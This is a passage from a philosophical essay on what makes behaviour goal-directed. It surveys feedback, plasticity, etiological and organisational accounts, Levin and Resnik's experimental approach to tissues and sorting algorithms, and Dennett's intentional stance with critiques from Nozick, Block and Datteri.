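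They first divided behaviour into active, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and passive, in which it doesn't. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy that carries the bird stays outside it. They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful, which is roughly what "goal-directed" means here, if an observer may interpret it as heading for a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is itself purposeful. A clock isn't, although it serves its owner's purpose, because its hands aren't heading for any particular final position.

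They next divided purposeful behaviour by whether feedback controls it. A flush toilet, the first example of feedback control in *The Things We Do*, needs a certain amount of water for each flush. As the tank fills, a float rises and shuts the valve, and when the level drops, the float sinks and opens it again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the gap between the actual state and the goal produces a change that narrows the gap. Rosenblueth and his co-authors kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. They excluded a snake's strike at a frog because it is over before a signal from the snake's eye could alter it. They still called the strike purposeful, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two remarks are consistent if the snake only has to see the frog before it strikes, but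 then the feedback amounts to taking aim.

Finally, they divided feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They suspected that humans differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

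This account does not need causes that come after their effects, because the torpedo responds at each moment to how far off course it is at that moment. Rosenblueth and colleagues also used the account to propose that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, since patients with cerebellar disease move much like a machine that corrects its course too strongly. Such a machine overshoots, corrects again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. When these patients lift a glass of water to their lips, the hand swings further from side to side as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

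In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to their definition of a goal because almost everything that moves ends up in some definite relation to something else. A firework burns its own fuel and comes down in a pond, but nobody thinks the pond was its goal. Taylor argued that nothing singles out one result as the goal of an inanimate thing unless the observer tacitly brings in human purposes. He proposed that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, though he used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

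Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or an automatic device was steering. This answers part of Taylor's objection, because the car turns when the man turns, whereas the firework doesn't turn towards the pond. But the observer may still pick out the wrong goal. If the man is walking to the station, the car is also on course for the station. To tell whether its goal is the man or the station, the observer has to see what the car does when the man goes somewhere else.

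Israel Scheffler raised a harder problem in 1959. A cat crouches at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Feedback from a mouse can't be guiding the cat, because there is no mouse to send it signals. Yet the cat is waiting for a mouse just as much as it would be if the hole were occupied.

One answer is to look for the goal in the cat's inputs. *Analysis of Purposive Systems* argues that a natural control system can be organised only around effects on its own inputs, because no other effects of its actions can matter to it. On this view, the cat compares what it sees and smells with a state it is set to reach. It detects no mouse, so it keeps waiting, much as a thermostat, which doesn't need a warm room to guide it, keeps calling for heat after the boiler has broken down.

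This reply changes what the goal is, however. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The thermostat has responded correctly to the temperature it measured, so the warm room was its owner's goal and not its own. That is easy to accept, but it's harder to accept that the cat is after the sight and smell of a mouse and not the mouse. A defender of the feedback account could say that the state inside the cat stands for a mouse. She would then have to explain how a state of the cat can be about a mouse that isn't there, which most people would explain using beliefs and desires.

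Some systems reach a goal without any stored target. In *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, Noble and Noble (2017) compare the immune system with a computer program by the biologist Richard Dawkins. The program starts from 28 random letters, copies them with occasional errors, and keeps whichever copy is closest to a line from Shakespeare. It works only because Dawkins wrote the line into it. When a new antigen enters the body, certain immune cells mutate the genes for their antibodies at about a million times the normal rate. The mutations are random, but cells whose antibodies fit the antigen multiply while the others die. No cell contains a description of the right antibody beforehand. Noble and Noble conclude that the immune system is goal-directed and that its goal is to protect the organism.

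The feedback in their example supports this conclusion, but their definition of a goal doesn't. They define a goal as the situation that an agent's action leads to. Immune reactions lead to hay fever, so this definition would make hay fever one of their goals, which is the fault Taylor found in the earlier definition.

### Persistence and plasticity

In the 1940s, R. B. Braithwaite had already explained goals in terms of what a system would do in different circumstances. A system that starts in a given state might meet various conditions. Each set of conditions leads to a different causal chain, and only some of these chains end at the goal. Braithwaite used the term "variancy" for the range of conditions under which the behaviour reaches the goal. Behaviour with a wide variancy is plastic. A rat that reaches the food when the left-hand passage is blocked, when the floor is wet and when it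 has hurt a leg behaves plastically with respect to the food. All of the causal chains run forwards in time, so Braithwaite did not need causes in the future either.

He could also explain some failures. A cat that misses a bird still had the bird as its goal, because its behaviour would have ended in a catch under many other conditions. But some systems almost never succeed. A migrating bird with a faulty sense of direction may fly out to sea whatever the weather, and it still seems to be trying to reach its winter grounds. To count those grounds as its goal, one has to appeal to the fact that other birds of its kind reach them, or that its ancestors did, and neither is a fact about what this bird would do.

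Braithwaite's account also seems to count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed. The ball ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it comes back if pushed. It has persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal.

Ernest Nagel added a requirement that excludes the ball in the bowl. In his view, a goal-directed system stays in a certain state because changes in some of its variables compensate for changes in others. In cold weather, for instance, a person's skin cools, and shivering keeps the person warm. Nagel required such variables to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow any value of one to occur with any value of another at a given moment. Skin temperature and shivering are independent in this sense, since a drug can stop the shivering and leave the skin cold. In the bowl, the ball's distance from the bottom is the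 disturbance, and the force pulling the ball back corrects it. For a ball of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, this force is roughly *mgx/R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Since *x* determines the force, the two can't vary independently.

A critic will point out that the formula contains *R*, so the shape of the bowl ties the force to the distance. Someone could flatten the bowl without moving the ball, just as someone could cut the wire between a thermostat and a boiler. In both cases a law of nature and a particular arrangement together link the variables. Nagel's defender can reply that the wire is a separate part whose job is to make the link, while the slope is just where the ball is. This reply seems right for the ball and the thermostat, but it means that whether a system has a goal can depend on how somebody divides it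 into variables.

Daniel McShea treats persistence and plasticity as outward signs and attributes them to something larger that surrounds and guides the system. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient that extends far beyond it, so wherever the bacterium strays, the gradient still directs it back. McShea and Gunnar Babcock call such a structure a field. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) describe a field as a physical structure spread out in space, with a value of some property at each point.

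Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, find fields helpful but object that we still need to know how living material interprets them. Two bacteria in the same gradient may swim in opposite directions if the chemical feeds one and poisons the other. McShea can answer that the bacterium's own machinery explains how it responds, while the gradient explains how it can keep finding its way back. The ball is still a problem for his view, since gravity is also a field that surrounds what it guides. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against forcing questions into an either-or form, and someone who thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees could say the ball has a very small amount of it.

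### Behaviour that occurs because of what it does

In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing does *B* for the sake of *G* when *B* tends to bring about *G* and occurs because it tends to bring about *G*. He gave a parallel account of what the parts of an organism are for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat, so regularity can't show which of the two it is for. But animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump, so the noise is a by-product even though doctors find it useful.

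Wright's conditions correctly count the cat's crouching at the empty mousehole as goal-directed. Crouching at mouseholes tends to get cats mice, and this cat crouches because of that tendency, which has helped it or its ancestors catch mice in the past. None of this requires a mouse in the hole today. Scheffler had made a similar suggestion about an infant who at first cries from discomfort and later cries to bring his mother, because crying has brought her before. The conditions also exclude the ball, because its tendency to end up at the bottom doesn't explain why it rolls.

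A person's behaviour can meet Wright's conditions even when the person doesn't intend the result. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) distinguishes goals in the strict sense, which a person represents and compares with how things stand, from results that merely strengthen the behaviour that produced them. Suppose an anxious man turns down a party invitation and feels relieved. The relief makes him a little more likely to turn down the next invitation, and he may even come to expect the relief. Castelfranchi denies that such a man has unconsciously weighed the relief against the party and chosen the relief. Yet he now refuses invitations partly because refusing brings relief, so by Wright's conditions he refuses them for the sake of relief. A friend could therefore be right that he stays at home to feel better, even if he is also right that he never intended this.

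Mark Bedau's counterexample to Wright uses clay crystals. When pieces break off a crystal growing in a stream, they can seed new crystals with the same structure, including its flaws. In Dawkins's version, one kind of clay happens to dam the streams it grows in. This creates shallow pools that dry out in summer, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more of the same clay. Damming streams tends to spread the clay, and stream-damming clay is so common because damming has spread it. Wright's conditions seem to hold, but few people would say that the clay dams streams in order to spread.

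Bedau thought the missing element was value. Beating hearts are good for animals, whereas spreading does clay no good. A follower of Wright could reply that the clay does have a goal in a minimal sense, and that people resist this only because clay is so simple. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain the difference between the clay and the heart. Bedau can explain the difference, but he then has to say what can be good for a thing that has no mind.

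### Goals as self-maintenance

Supporters of the organisational approach answer that an organism's goal is its own upkeep. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, traces the approach to Kant, who described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. Kant did not think science could show how a mechanism might be like that, but his modern successors think it can.

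They first distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a physical or chemical change, such as the flow of blood. A constraint, such as the wall of an artery, shapes a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. Over a longer period the wall wears, and other processes, shaped by other constraints, produce and repair it. A set of constraints has "closure" when each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. For example, the heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. A system organised in this way maintains the conditions for its own existence, and each part's function is its contribution to maintaining them. The clay isn't organised in this way, because its parts don't produce and repair one another.

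The organisational approach appeals to how a system maintains itself in the present, whereas Wright appealed to the past. If a goat's evolutionary history is the standard, a goat born with two legs is defective. On the organisational approach, as Cuciniello reads it, that goat is on a par with other goats as long as its parts keep it going.

Thomas Teufel doubts that anything can maintain itself in the required sense. An animal on Monday affects its own parts, and on Friday the altered parts make up an animal. If an animal is simply the sum of its parts, Friday's animal isn't quite the one that acted on Monday, and an ordinary mechanism has produced one thing from another. If it is exactly the same animal, it seems to have caused itself. Cuciniello replies that the whole that stays the same is the set of relations between the constraints, not the matter that makes them up. Cells in the stomach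 lining die within days, but the lining still holds in the acid and the blood still feeds it.

Cuciniello thinks this reply succeeds only for an organism whose organisation stays the same, and that it narrows the idea of goals to physiological upkeep. A tadpole, by contrast, breaks down much of its own body to become a frog. Some supporters of the approach therefore count regulated change among an organism's goals, but Cuciniello doubts that this version still explains goals in purely natural terms.

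Behaviour is also hard to fit into this view. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* treats a goal as a temporary pull on an animal's sensing and moving, within a larger network of means and ends that leads back to the animal's self-maintenance. This could cover a cat stalking a bird, but it doesn't obviously cover a honeybee that stings a bear and dies, unless the self being maintained is the colony.

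### Goals as hypotheses about control

Levin and Resnik have given up looking for conditions that all goal-directed things must meet. They hold that a system has a goal whenever the tools people use on goal-directed systems, such as control theory and behavioural science, let a scientist predict and control it well. This resembles Dennett's view that a system has the goals that best predict its behaviour, but Levin and Resnik put more weight on what an experimenter can get the system to do. They call a thermostat an agent because, unlike a lump of granite, it can return to a set temperature after a disturbance. They don't claim that it is conscious, or that it has a purpose in the sense of being able to think about its goals.

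They treat the claim that a tissue has a goal as a hypothesis, which only experiments that disturb the tissue can support. A large, orderly result from a small intervention is one sign that the hypothesis is right. They cite frogs that took a year and a half to regrow a leg, though the treatment lasted only the first 24 hours. An experimenter could never have done this by directing each cell, so in their view the cells must have supplied much of the skill.

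A 2017 experiment from Levin's laboratory gives a better idea of how a goal might be stored. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a piece. Fallon Durant and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of some worms and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into ordinary-looking worms with one head. When the researchers later cut these one-headed worms up in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces also grew two heads, although nobody had altered the worms' genes. Levin and Resnik describe planarian tissue as storing an electrical memory of what it should build if injured.

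The octanol had a lasting effect that the worms' anatomy didn't reveal, but the tissue need not contain anything like a plan of a two-headed worm. The treatment may simply have left the worms unstable, so that a wound at the tail end sometimes grows a head. That would also explain why the proportion of two-headed worms was much the same in both rounds. To decide between the two explanations, one could disturb a worm halfway through growing its second head and see whether it compensates. If it did so in several different ways, the two-headed body would look much more like a goal.

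Levin has also studied sorting algorithms, simple programs that put lists of numbers in order. Usually one program moves all the numbers. Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin instead gave each of 100 numbers its own rule, such as swapping places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. They then made some numbers faulty, so that they wouldn't move when they should. The lists still became fairly orderly. Some became less orderly for a while as numbers moved around a faulty one, and the researchers compared this to an animal's ability to delay gratification.

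In another version, half of the numbers followed one sorting rule and half followed another. Numbers with the same rule tended to cluster during the sorting. The share of a number's neighbours that followed the same rule rose from about half at the start to around two-thirds, then fell back to about half when the list was in order. No step in the program checks which rule a neighbouring number follows.

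The gathering goes beyond what anyone wrote the program to do, but that doesn't show that it was a goal. One rule may simply move numbers faster than another, so that numbers with the same rule bunch together as runners of similar ability do in a race. The movements also fail Wright's second condition, because nobody chose the rules for their tendency to bring numbers with the same rule together, and no earlier gathering explains why the numbers follow those rules. Sorting the list is a better candidate for a goal, since the lists end up nearly in order despite the faults, but the rules were written to sort, so this outcome doesn't go beyond the plan.

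### Moving a thing and seeing how it fares

Bourrat and Barron agree that talking about a thing's goals can be useful, but they don't think this shows that it has any. They propose a thought experiment to find out which living things are candidates for having goals. They imagine moving the thing from its place to a random spot elsewhere in its normal environment, and ask whether it could keep itself going and reproduce for a time. If it could do so only after being put back in a particular position within something larger, any goal probably belongs to the larger thing.

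A human gene fails this test. If it were moved at random within the cell nucleus, it generally wouldn't be copied, because copying has to start at special sites that a single gene lacks. A heart fails unless a surgeon connects it, and a skin graft fails without a blood supply. Many single cells pass, though a long motor neuron doesn't. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, as beekeepers show when they move a hive.

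Whether something is a candidate for having goals can depend on its surroundings. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in the genome. Some carry the instructions for all the proteins they need to do this, so they are candidates in any suitable cell. Others need proteins made by the first kind, so they are candidates only in cells where that kind is active.

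Bourrat and Barron say their test is crude, and they don't offer it as proof that anything has a goal. It gives odd results if one treats it as more than a crude test. A mule surely looks for food and can look after itself, but it can't reproduce. A homing torpedo fails the test completely, though they apply it only to living things. They consider only survival and reproduction as goals, but grant that it would be just as legitimate to call catching prey a cheetah's goal.

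They are more interested in what goal-based explanations leave out. One line is enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood, but describing the fluid flow, the muscle and the nerves takes a book. The short version is useful even though the heart isn't a candidate for having goals. But biologists once thought that worker bees were there to serve the queen and raise her young. This sounded like an explanation, but it hid the fact that the workers collectively have considerable control over the queen. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards explained some animal behaviour as being for the good of the group, and his critics answered that he had overlooked what happened to the individuals in it.

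The two sides disagree less about some cases than their general claims suggest. A piece of flatworm can grow into a whole flatworm, so it does far better in the relocation test than a piece of human skin, and Bourrat and Barron mention the success of tissue grafts in flatworms. They would disagree with Levin and Resnik about the human skin, and about the networks of genes that Levin and Resnik say can learn. Samir Okasha asks in *Goal attributions in biology* whether statements about goals are literally true and, if they aren't, whether they are a bias that biologists should get rid of or a useful guide to research. Bourrat and Barron think talk of what a gene wants is at best a useful guide, while Levin and Resnik think such talk needs no further justification if it keeps leading to discoveries.

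One difficulty with Levin and Resnik's position is that how well an experimenter can control a tissue depends on the experimenter's tools as well as on the tissue. They accept that detecting an agent depends on the observer. But suppose somebody invented a cheap machine for placing cells one by one, so that building an eye directly became easier than prompting cells to build it. Goal-based methods would no longer be the best way to control the tissue, yet it would be strange to conclude that the tissue had lost a goal, since it would not have changed. Levin and Resnik could reply that successful control is evidence of a goal, not what having a goal consists in. They would then need to explain what having a goal does consist in, and an obvious place to start would be the persistence and plasticity that they require of even the simplest agents.

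### What these accounts imply for the garage and the mound

On all of these accounts except the organisational approach, destroying the neighbour's car was not a goal of the man's action when he burned down his garage. On the feedback and plasticity accounts, this is because he would adjust nothing to make sure that the car burned, which is much the same reason as Bratman's. On Wright's conditions, the fire tends to destroy the car, but the man doesn't light it because of that, so the ruined car is a by-product, like the sound of a heart. An experimenter following Levin and Resnik could stop him by cancelling the insurance but not by moving the car. The organisational approach gives no clear answer, because neither the car nor the garage has much to do with keeping the man alive.

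These verdicts don't depend on what the man knows, so they would be the same if he had never noticed the car. The accounts can therefore rule out its destruction as a goal, but they can't determine whether he destroyed it intentionally.

Ventilation is much more plausibly a goal of the termites' building. It meets Wright's conditions if termites build as they do because mounds of that shape kept earlier colonies supplied with air. On the organisational approach, the mound is a constraint on the flow of air, the air keeps the workers alive, and the workers maintain the mound. A single worker would not survive long alone or found a new colony, so Bourrat and Barron's test favours attributing any goal to the whole colony.

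On the feedback account, the answer depends on what the workers respond to. If stale air or a draught leads them to alter the mound until the air is right again, the state of the air controls the building. If they respond only to the soil and the other termites they bump into, the mound may ventilate the nest very reliably without any such control. An experimenter could test this by changing only the air. The same experiment would show persistence and plasticity if colonies restored the flow after different kinds of damage and by different alterations to the mound.

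These accounts therefore allow for a goal that nobody intends. They don't show that the ventilation is also a purpose, because the worker doesn't act in order to produce it, and it remains an open question whether a colony can act for a purpose at all.

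## The view that a system has the goals that best predict it

Levin and Resnik decide whether a tissue has a goal by how well goal-based methods let a scientist predict and control it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) applied a similar standard to minds much earlier. Dennett held that if an observer can reliably predict what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Its goals are the ones in the set of beliefs and desires that best predicts its behavior. On this view, if attributing a desire to win to a chess computer predicts its moves well enough, there is nothing more to find out about whether it wants to win, although most people would suppose that an observer has to settle that question before using the desire to predict its moves.

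### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move. He described three ways of predicting the move, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, a player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to follow the energy from each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This is possible in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to do it. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong. For example, a player can predict without any knowledge of chess that the machine won't reply if it isn't plugged in.

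From the design stance, she ignores the machine's materials and assumes that it will work as designed. If she has a copy of the program, she can follow its instructions one by one until she reaches the move. The smallest working parts she considers can range from single switches to whole routines for generating strategies.

By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs were too complicated for their designers to predict in this way. A player could still predict the computer's move by working out which move would be best, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate. This is taking the intentional stance. Her prediction depends on what information she assumes the computer has. If it has a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, its best move may be a trap that would be pointless against anyone else.

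Each stance makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail. A blown fuse can make predictions from both the design stance and the intentional stance fail, because both assume that the machine is working. A flaw in the program affects only the intentional stance, which also assumes that the program is good. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

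### The steps of the strategy

Dennett recommends first deciding to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. She predicts that it will do what those beliefs and desires make reasonable. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, someone who has never studied mice can predict that it will go toward the cheese. She only has to assume that the mouse has noticed both, wants to eat and wants to avoid the cat.

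The observer needs rules for attributing beliefs and desires to the agent. She assumes that it believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has allowed it to learn. A guest at a party could easily compare the number of people wearing glasses with the number wearing trousers, but he probably has no belief about this because he has no use for one. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. For desires, she starts with food, comfort, survival and freedom from pain, then adds whatever the agent thinks will help it get them. Creatures that can talk may also have desires that no one could guess from the rest of their behaviour, such as for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy.

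An observer who follows the rule about beliefs will presume that agents foresee the obvious results of their actions. Dennett notes that a man who watched somebody load a gun will need an outlandish story to persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. The observer will therefore treat many outcomes beyond the plan as foreseen, unless the agent can explain how he missed them.

### Lecterns and thermostats

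With a little ingenuity, the strategy even works on furniture. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put, because a rational agent with that belief and desire would do so.

He excludes the lectern because attributing a belief and a desire to it gives nobody any new predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and he chose the belief and the desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, such attributions often yield predictions that no other practical method could. So an attribution must predict reliably and do better than the simpler stances.

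This condition still seems to count many simple things as having goals. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and describes the more cautious varieties of apple tree as taking longer to conclude that it is spring. He also mentions an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but is sometimes fooled into taking a worse one. A critic may object that if "wants" applies to lightning, it applies too widely to tell us anything about people.

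Dennett accepts that these cases differ from people only in degree, but he thinks the difference is enormous. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen states that we could call beliefs, and they are hardly about heat, since the same device with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose an engineer gives it a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the particular room it heats, but Dennett sees no point at which real belief begins.

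That explains why we learn so little about a thermostat by attributing goals to it, but not why the thermostat counts as having goals when the lectern doesn't. An engineer who understands the switch gains nothing by asking what the thermostat wants, as Dennett more or less admits. If attributing goals has to do better than the simpler stances, the thermostat shouldn't count, or should count only for people who don't know how it works. Dennett could drop the thermostat as an example without changing anything important he says about chess computers or people.

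### What the Martian misses

Robert Nozick saw that the comparison with simpler stances could make whether people have minds depend on who is observing them. He imagined Martians so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street from physics alone. If they don't need the intentional stance, it may seem that people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

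Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have moved his fingers differently, or another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. The Martians would miss the pattern if they didn't see that these different movements are all ways of ordering the shares.

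He then imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks her husband to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating what happens at every junction and near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

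A Martian who could calculate all that could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, and might notice that the variations all end in the same order for shares. So Dennett probably exaggerates when he suggests that physics would leave the Martian baffled. But this supports Dennett's main point, since the Martian would be discovering the pattern rather than inventing it.

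Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He printed frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black squares, and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there isn't too much noise, sending the rule and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer. As the noise increases, the list grows until using the rule saves no bits. By his test, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than dot by dot, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

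His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Someone could in principle arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess against itself, though on one estimate for a similar machine this would take about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell hundreds of thousands of times. She could also predict White's next move by working out the best one, and she would often be right with far less calculation. Nothing in the grid is hidden and no single cell has the goal of winning, but treating the system as a chess player makes it much easier to predict.

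However, a description can save work without showing that a system has goals. A tide table compresses many measurements of the sea, but the sea doesn't want anything. Dennett also needs the claim that the best compact description of a person uses beliefs and desires, which is plausible because nobody has a rival description that is nearly as good. Millhouse (2021), one of several writers to give the idea a more mathematical form, proposes a more strongly realist criterion. He asks how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as containing a pattern, and argues that a short program is enough if the system clearly contains it. This seems to rule out reading a game of chess into the vibrations of a lectern, because the program would have to be about as long as a record of the game.

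### Rival interpretations of one person

The observer doesn't create the patterns, but Dennett thinks she may have to choose between them. In his example, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, but they idealise her differently and sometimes make different predictions. Brown expects her to take her own life and Jones doesn't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. But Jones never claimed to be right every time, and Brown has also made mistakes, for instance about what she would order in a restaurant. If neither predicts her better in the long run, Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which beliefs and desires she really had.

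Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature in different numbers. The comparison doesn't fit Brown and Jones, because they make different bets about what Ella will do.

Dennett can still say that an observer is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. This answers anyone who thinks that attributed goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't answer John Searle, whose objection rests on consciousness. Dennett also expects ties between rival interpretations of a person to be very rare, for the same reason that a long coded message hardly ever has two unrelated decipherings. But an intention to die is hard to leave to an observer's preference. Most people would say that Ella either had it or didn't, and would want more than predictive success to decide the question.

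### A machine that looks up its replies

Block held in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. His example is a conversation machine whose programmers have written out and stored every possible hour-long conversation in which one of the speakers talks sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the present one and prints the next line. An observer could predict its replies very well by treating it as an ordinary person with ordinary beliefs, though it only looks up stored lines.

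Dennett doesn't mention Block, but his work suggests an answer. He points out that when a system has to handle, say, ten per cent more inputs, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. A table of conversations would become too large to build. If the human speaker had only twenty sensible remarks to choose from at each of thirty turns, the table would need about 10³⁹ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in a human body. So anything that really does talk sensibly for an hour must use a more compact method than a table.

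This is a good reason not to worry that a real person or chess computer might be a lookup table. It doesn't refute Block, because his claim is about what intelligence is. Dennett's claim is likewise about what having a belief is, and a machine can be a counterexample to it even if nobody could build one. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, grants that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. One such fault might be that it runs out of replies after an hour, but its programmers could prepare longer conversations. A more promising defence of Dennett's view is to require that the predictable behaviour come from some economical process inside the system. This concedes part of Block's point but doesn't change what the view implies about any actual agent.

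### Agents who aren't rational

Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Dennett thinks it would take some explaining before anyone could attribute to him the belief that rabbits are birds. Critics such as Stephen Stich object that we don't stop attributing beliefs and desires to people when they reason badly, as they undoubtedly do at times. In the Wason selection task, for example, people might see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and have to say which ones to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4, although only E and 7 could break the rule.

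Dennett has the observer start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational. When a prediction fails, the observer looks for something the agent didn't see or hear, and only then doubts its reasoning. If a creature draws a certain inference about some subjects but not others, the observer can write a separate rule for each subject. As the exceptions increase, the observer ends up describing how the creature works, which is the design stance. When people contradict or deceive themselves, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

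Revisions like these can't save every attribution, according to Dennett. He counts an interpretation as refuted once it needs far-fetched stories to defend it, such as the claim that a woman who fired a gun didn't believe it was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. This is fair but incomplete, because he gives no rule for when a story has become too far-fetched.

### Beliefs and desires without rationality

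In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) argues that the intentional stance combines two assumptions that people can make separately: that a system has beliefs and desires, and that it acts rationally on them.

Suppose the battery light comes on in a robotic vacuum cleaner, and two people both think that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. To predict its movements, they must also assume some link between these states and what it does. The first person assumes that it will do the most rational thing. The second assumes a rule that if it wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Both expect it to head for the kitchen. But the second may add other rules, such as that it turns around and stops in some conditions, and their predictions will then differ. She can use her rules without asking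 whether they are rational, and they could even include a fallacy, such as inferring *a* from *b* and "if *a*, then *b*".

An observer can also assume rationality without attributing a mind. In his "rational analysis", the psychologist John Anderson predicts behaviour by working out what would be best, given a goal, an environment and limited computing power. Datteri concludes that researchers who only ask people whether a robot has a mind are studying half of the intentional stance, and that the other half, the assumption of rationality, is vague because Dennett declines to say what rationality is. Two observers could agree on the robot's rationality, beliefs and desires and still predict different movements.

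A defender of Dennett can reply that the assumption of rationality covers cases for which nobody has written a rule. If someone has left a bin in front of the docking station, the second person's first rule still predicts that the robot will go to the kitchen, but not what it will do next. The first person expects it to go round the bin. However, many robots would bump into the bin, and a person with a good list of rules would predict those robots better. This is a problem for the view that a system has the goals that best predict it, since the best attribution might include beliefs and desires without treating the system as rational. Datteri suggests that such an attribution could belong to a kind of design stance that Dennett never explicitly discussed.

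### New circumstances

A goal attributed to a system can predict everything the system has done so far and still fail when circumstances change. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the sea at night, and an observer on a dark beach could predict their movements very well by supposing that they want to reach the water. On a beach with bright hotels behind it, the same supposition would often fail, because many hatchlings crawl inland towards the lights.

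A defender can say that reliable prediction was always meant to include cases nobody has seen yet, so a desire for the sea was never quite the right attribution. This protects the definition, but the observer still needs a reason to trust the next attribution. Dennett finds one in the system's history, since evolution has shaped living things to believe and want roughly what they should, and engineers have done something similar for thermostats. He grants that this doesn't explain how the machinery works. Evolution also shaped turtles for beaches without hotels, so their history gives an observer the least support in new conditions, where it is most needed.

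To predict what a system will do in unusual circumstances, an observer has to know something about how it works inside. Dennett could accept this, because he compared attributing intelligence to taking out a loan that a theory has to repay by finding the mechanism behind it.

### Telling an aim from a by-product

The hotel lights also help distinguish two goal attributions that make the same prediction on a dark beach. Dennett gives similar examples. In one, a researcher trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. While the bar stays in place, we could describe the mouse either as trying to press the bar or as merely repeating four steps and a jab. If the researcher moves the bar an inch further away, a mouse that is trying to press it will take a fifth step, while one that is repeating a movement will jab at the air. In another example, a man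 learns to press the button under the longer of two pictures. The researcher can test whether he is choosing the picture that is longer or the one that looks longer by showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal.

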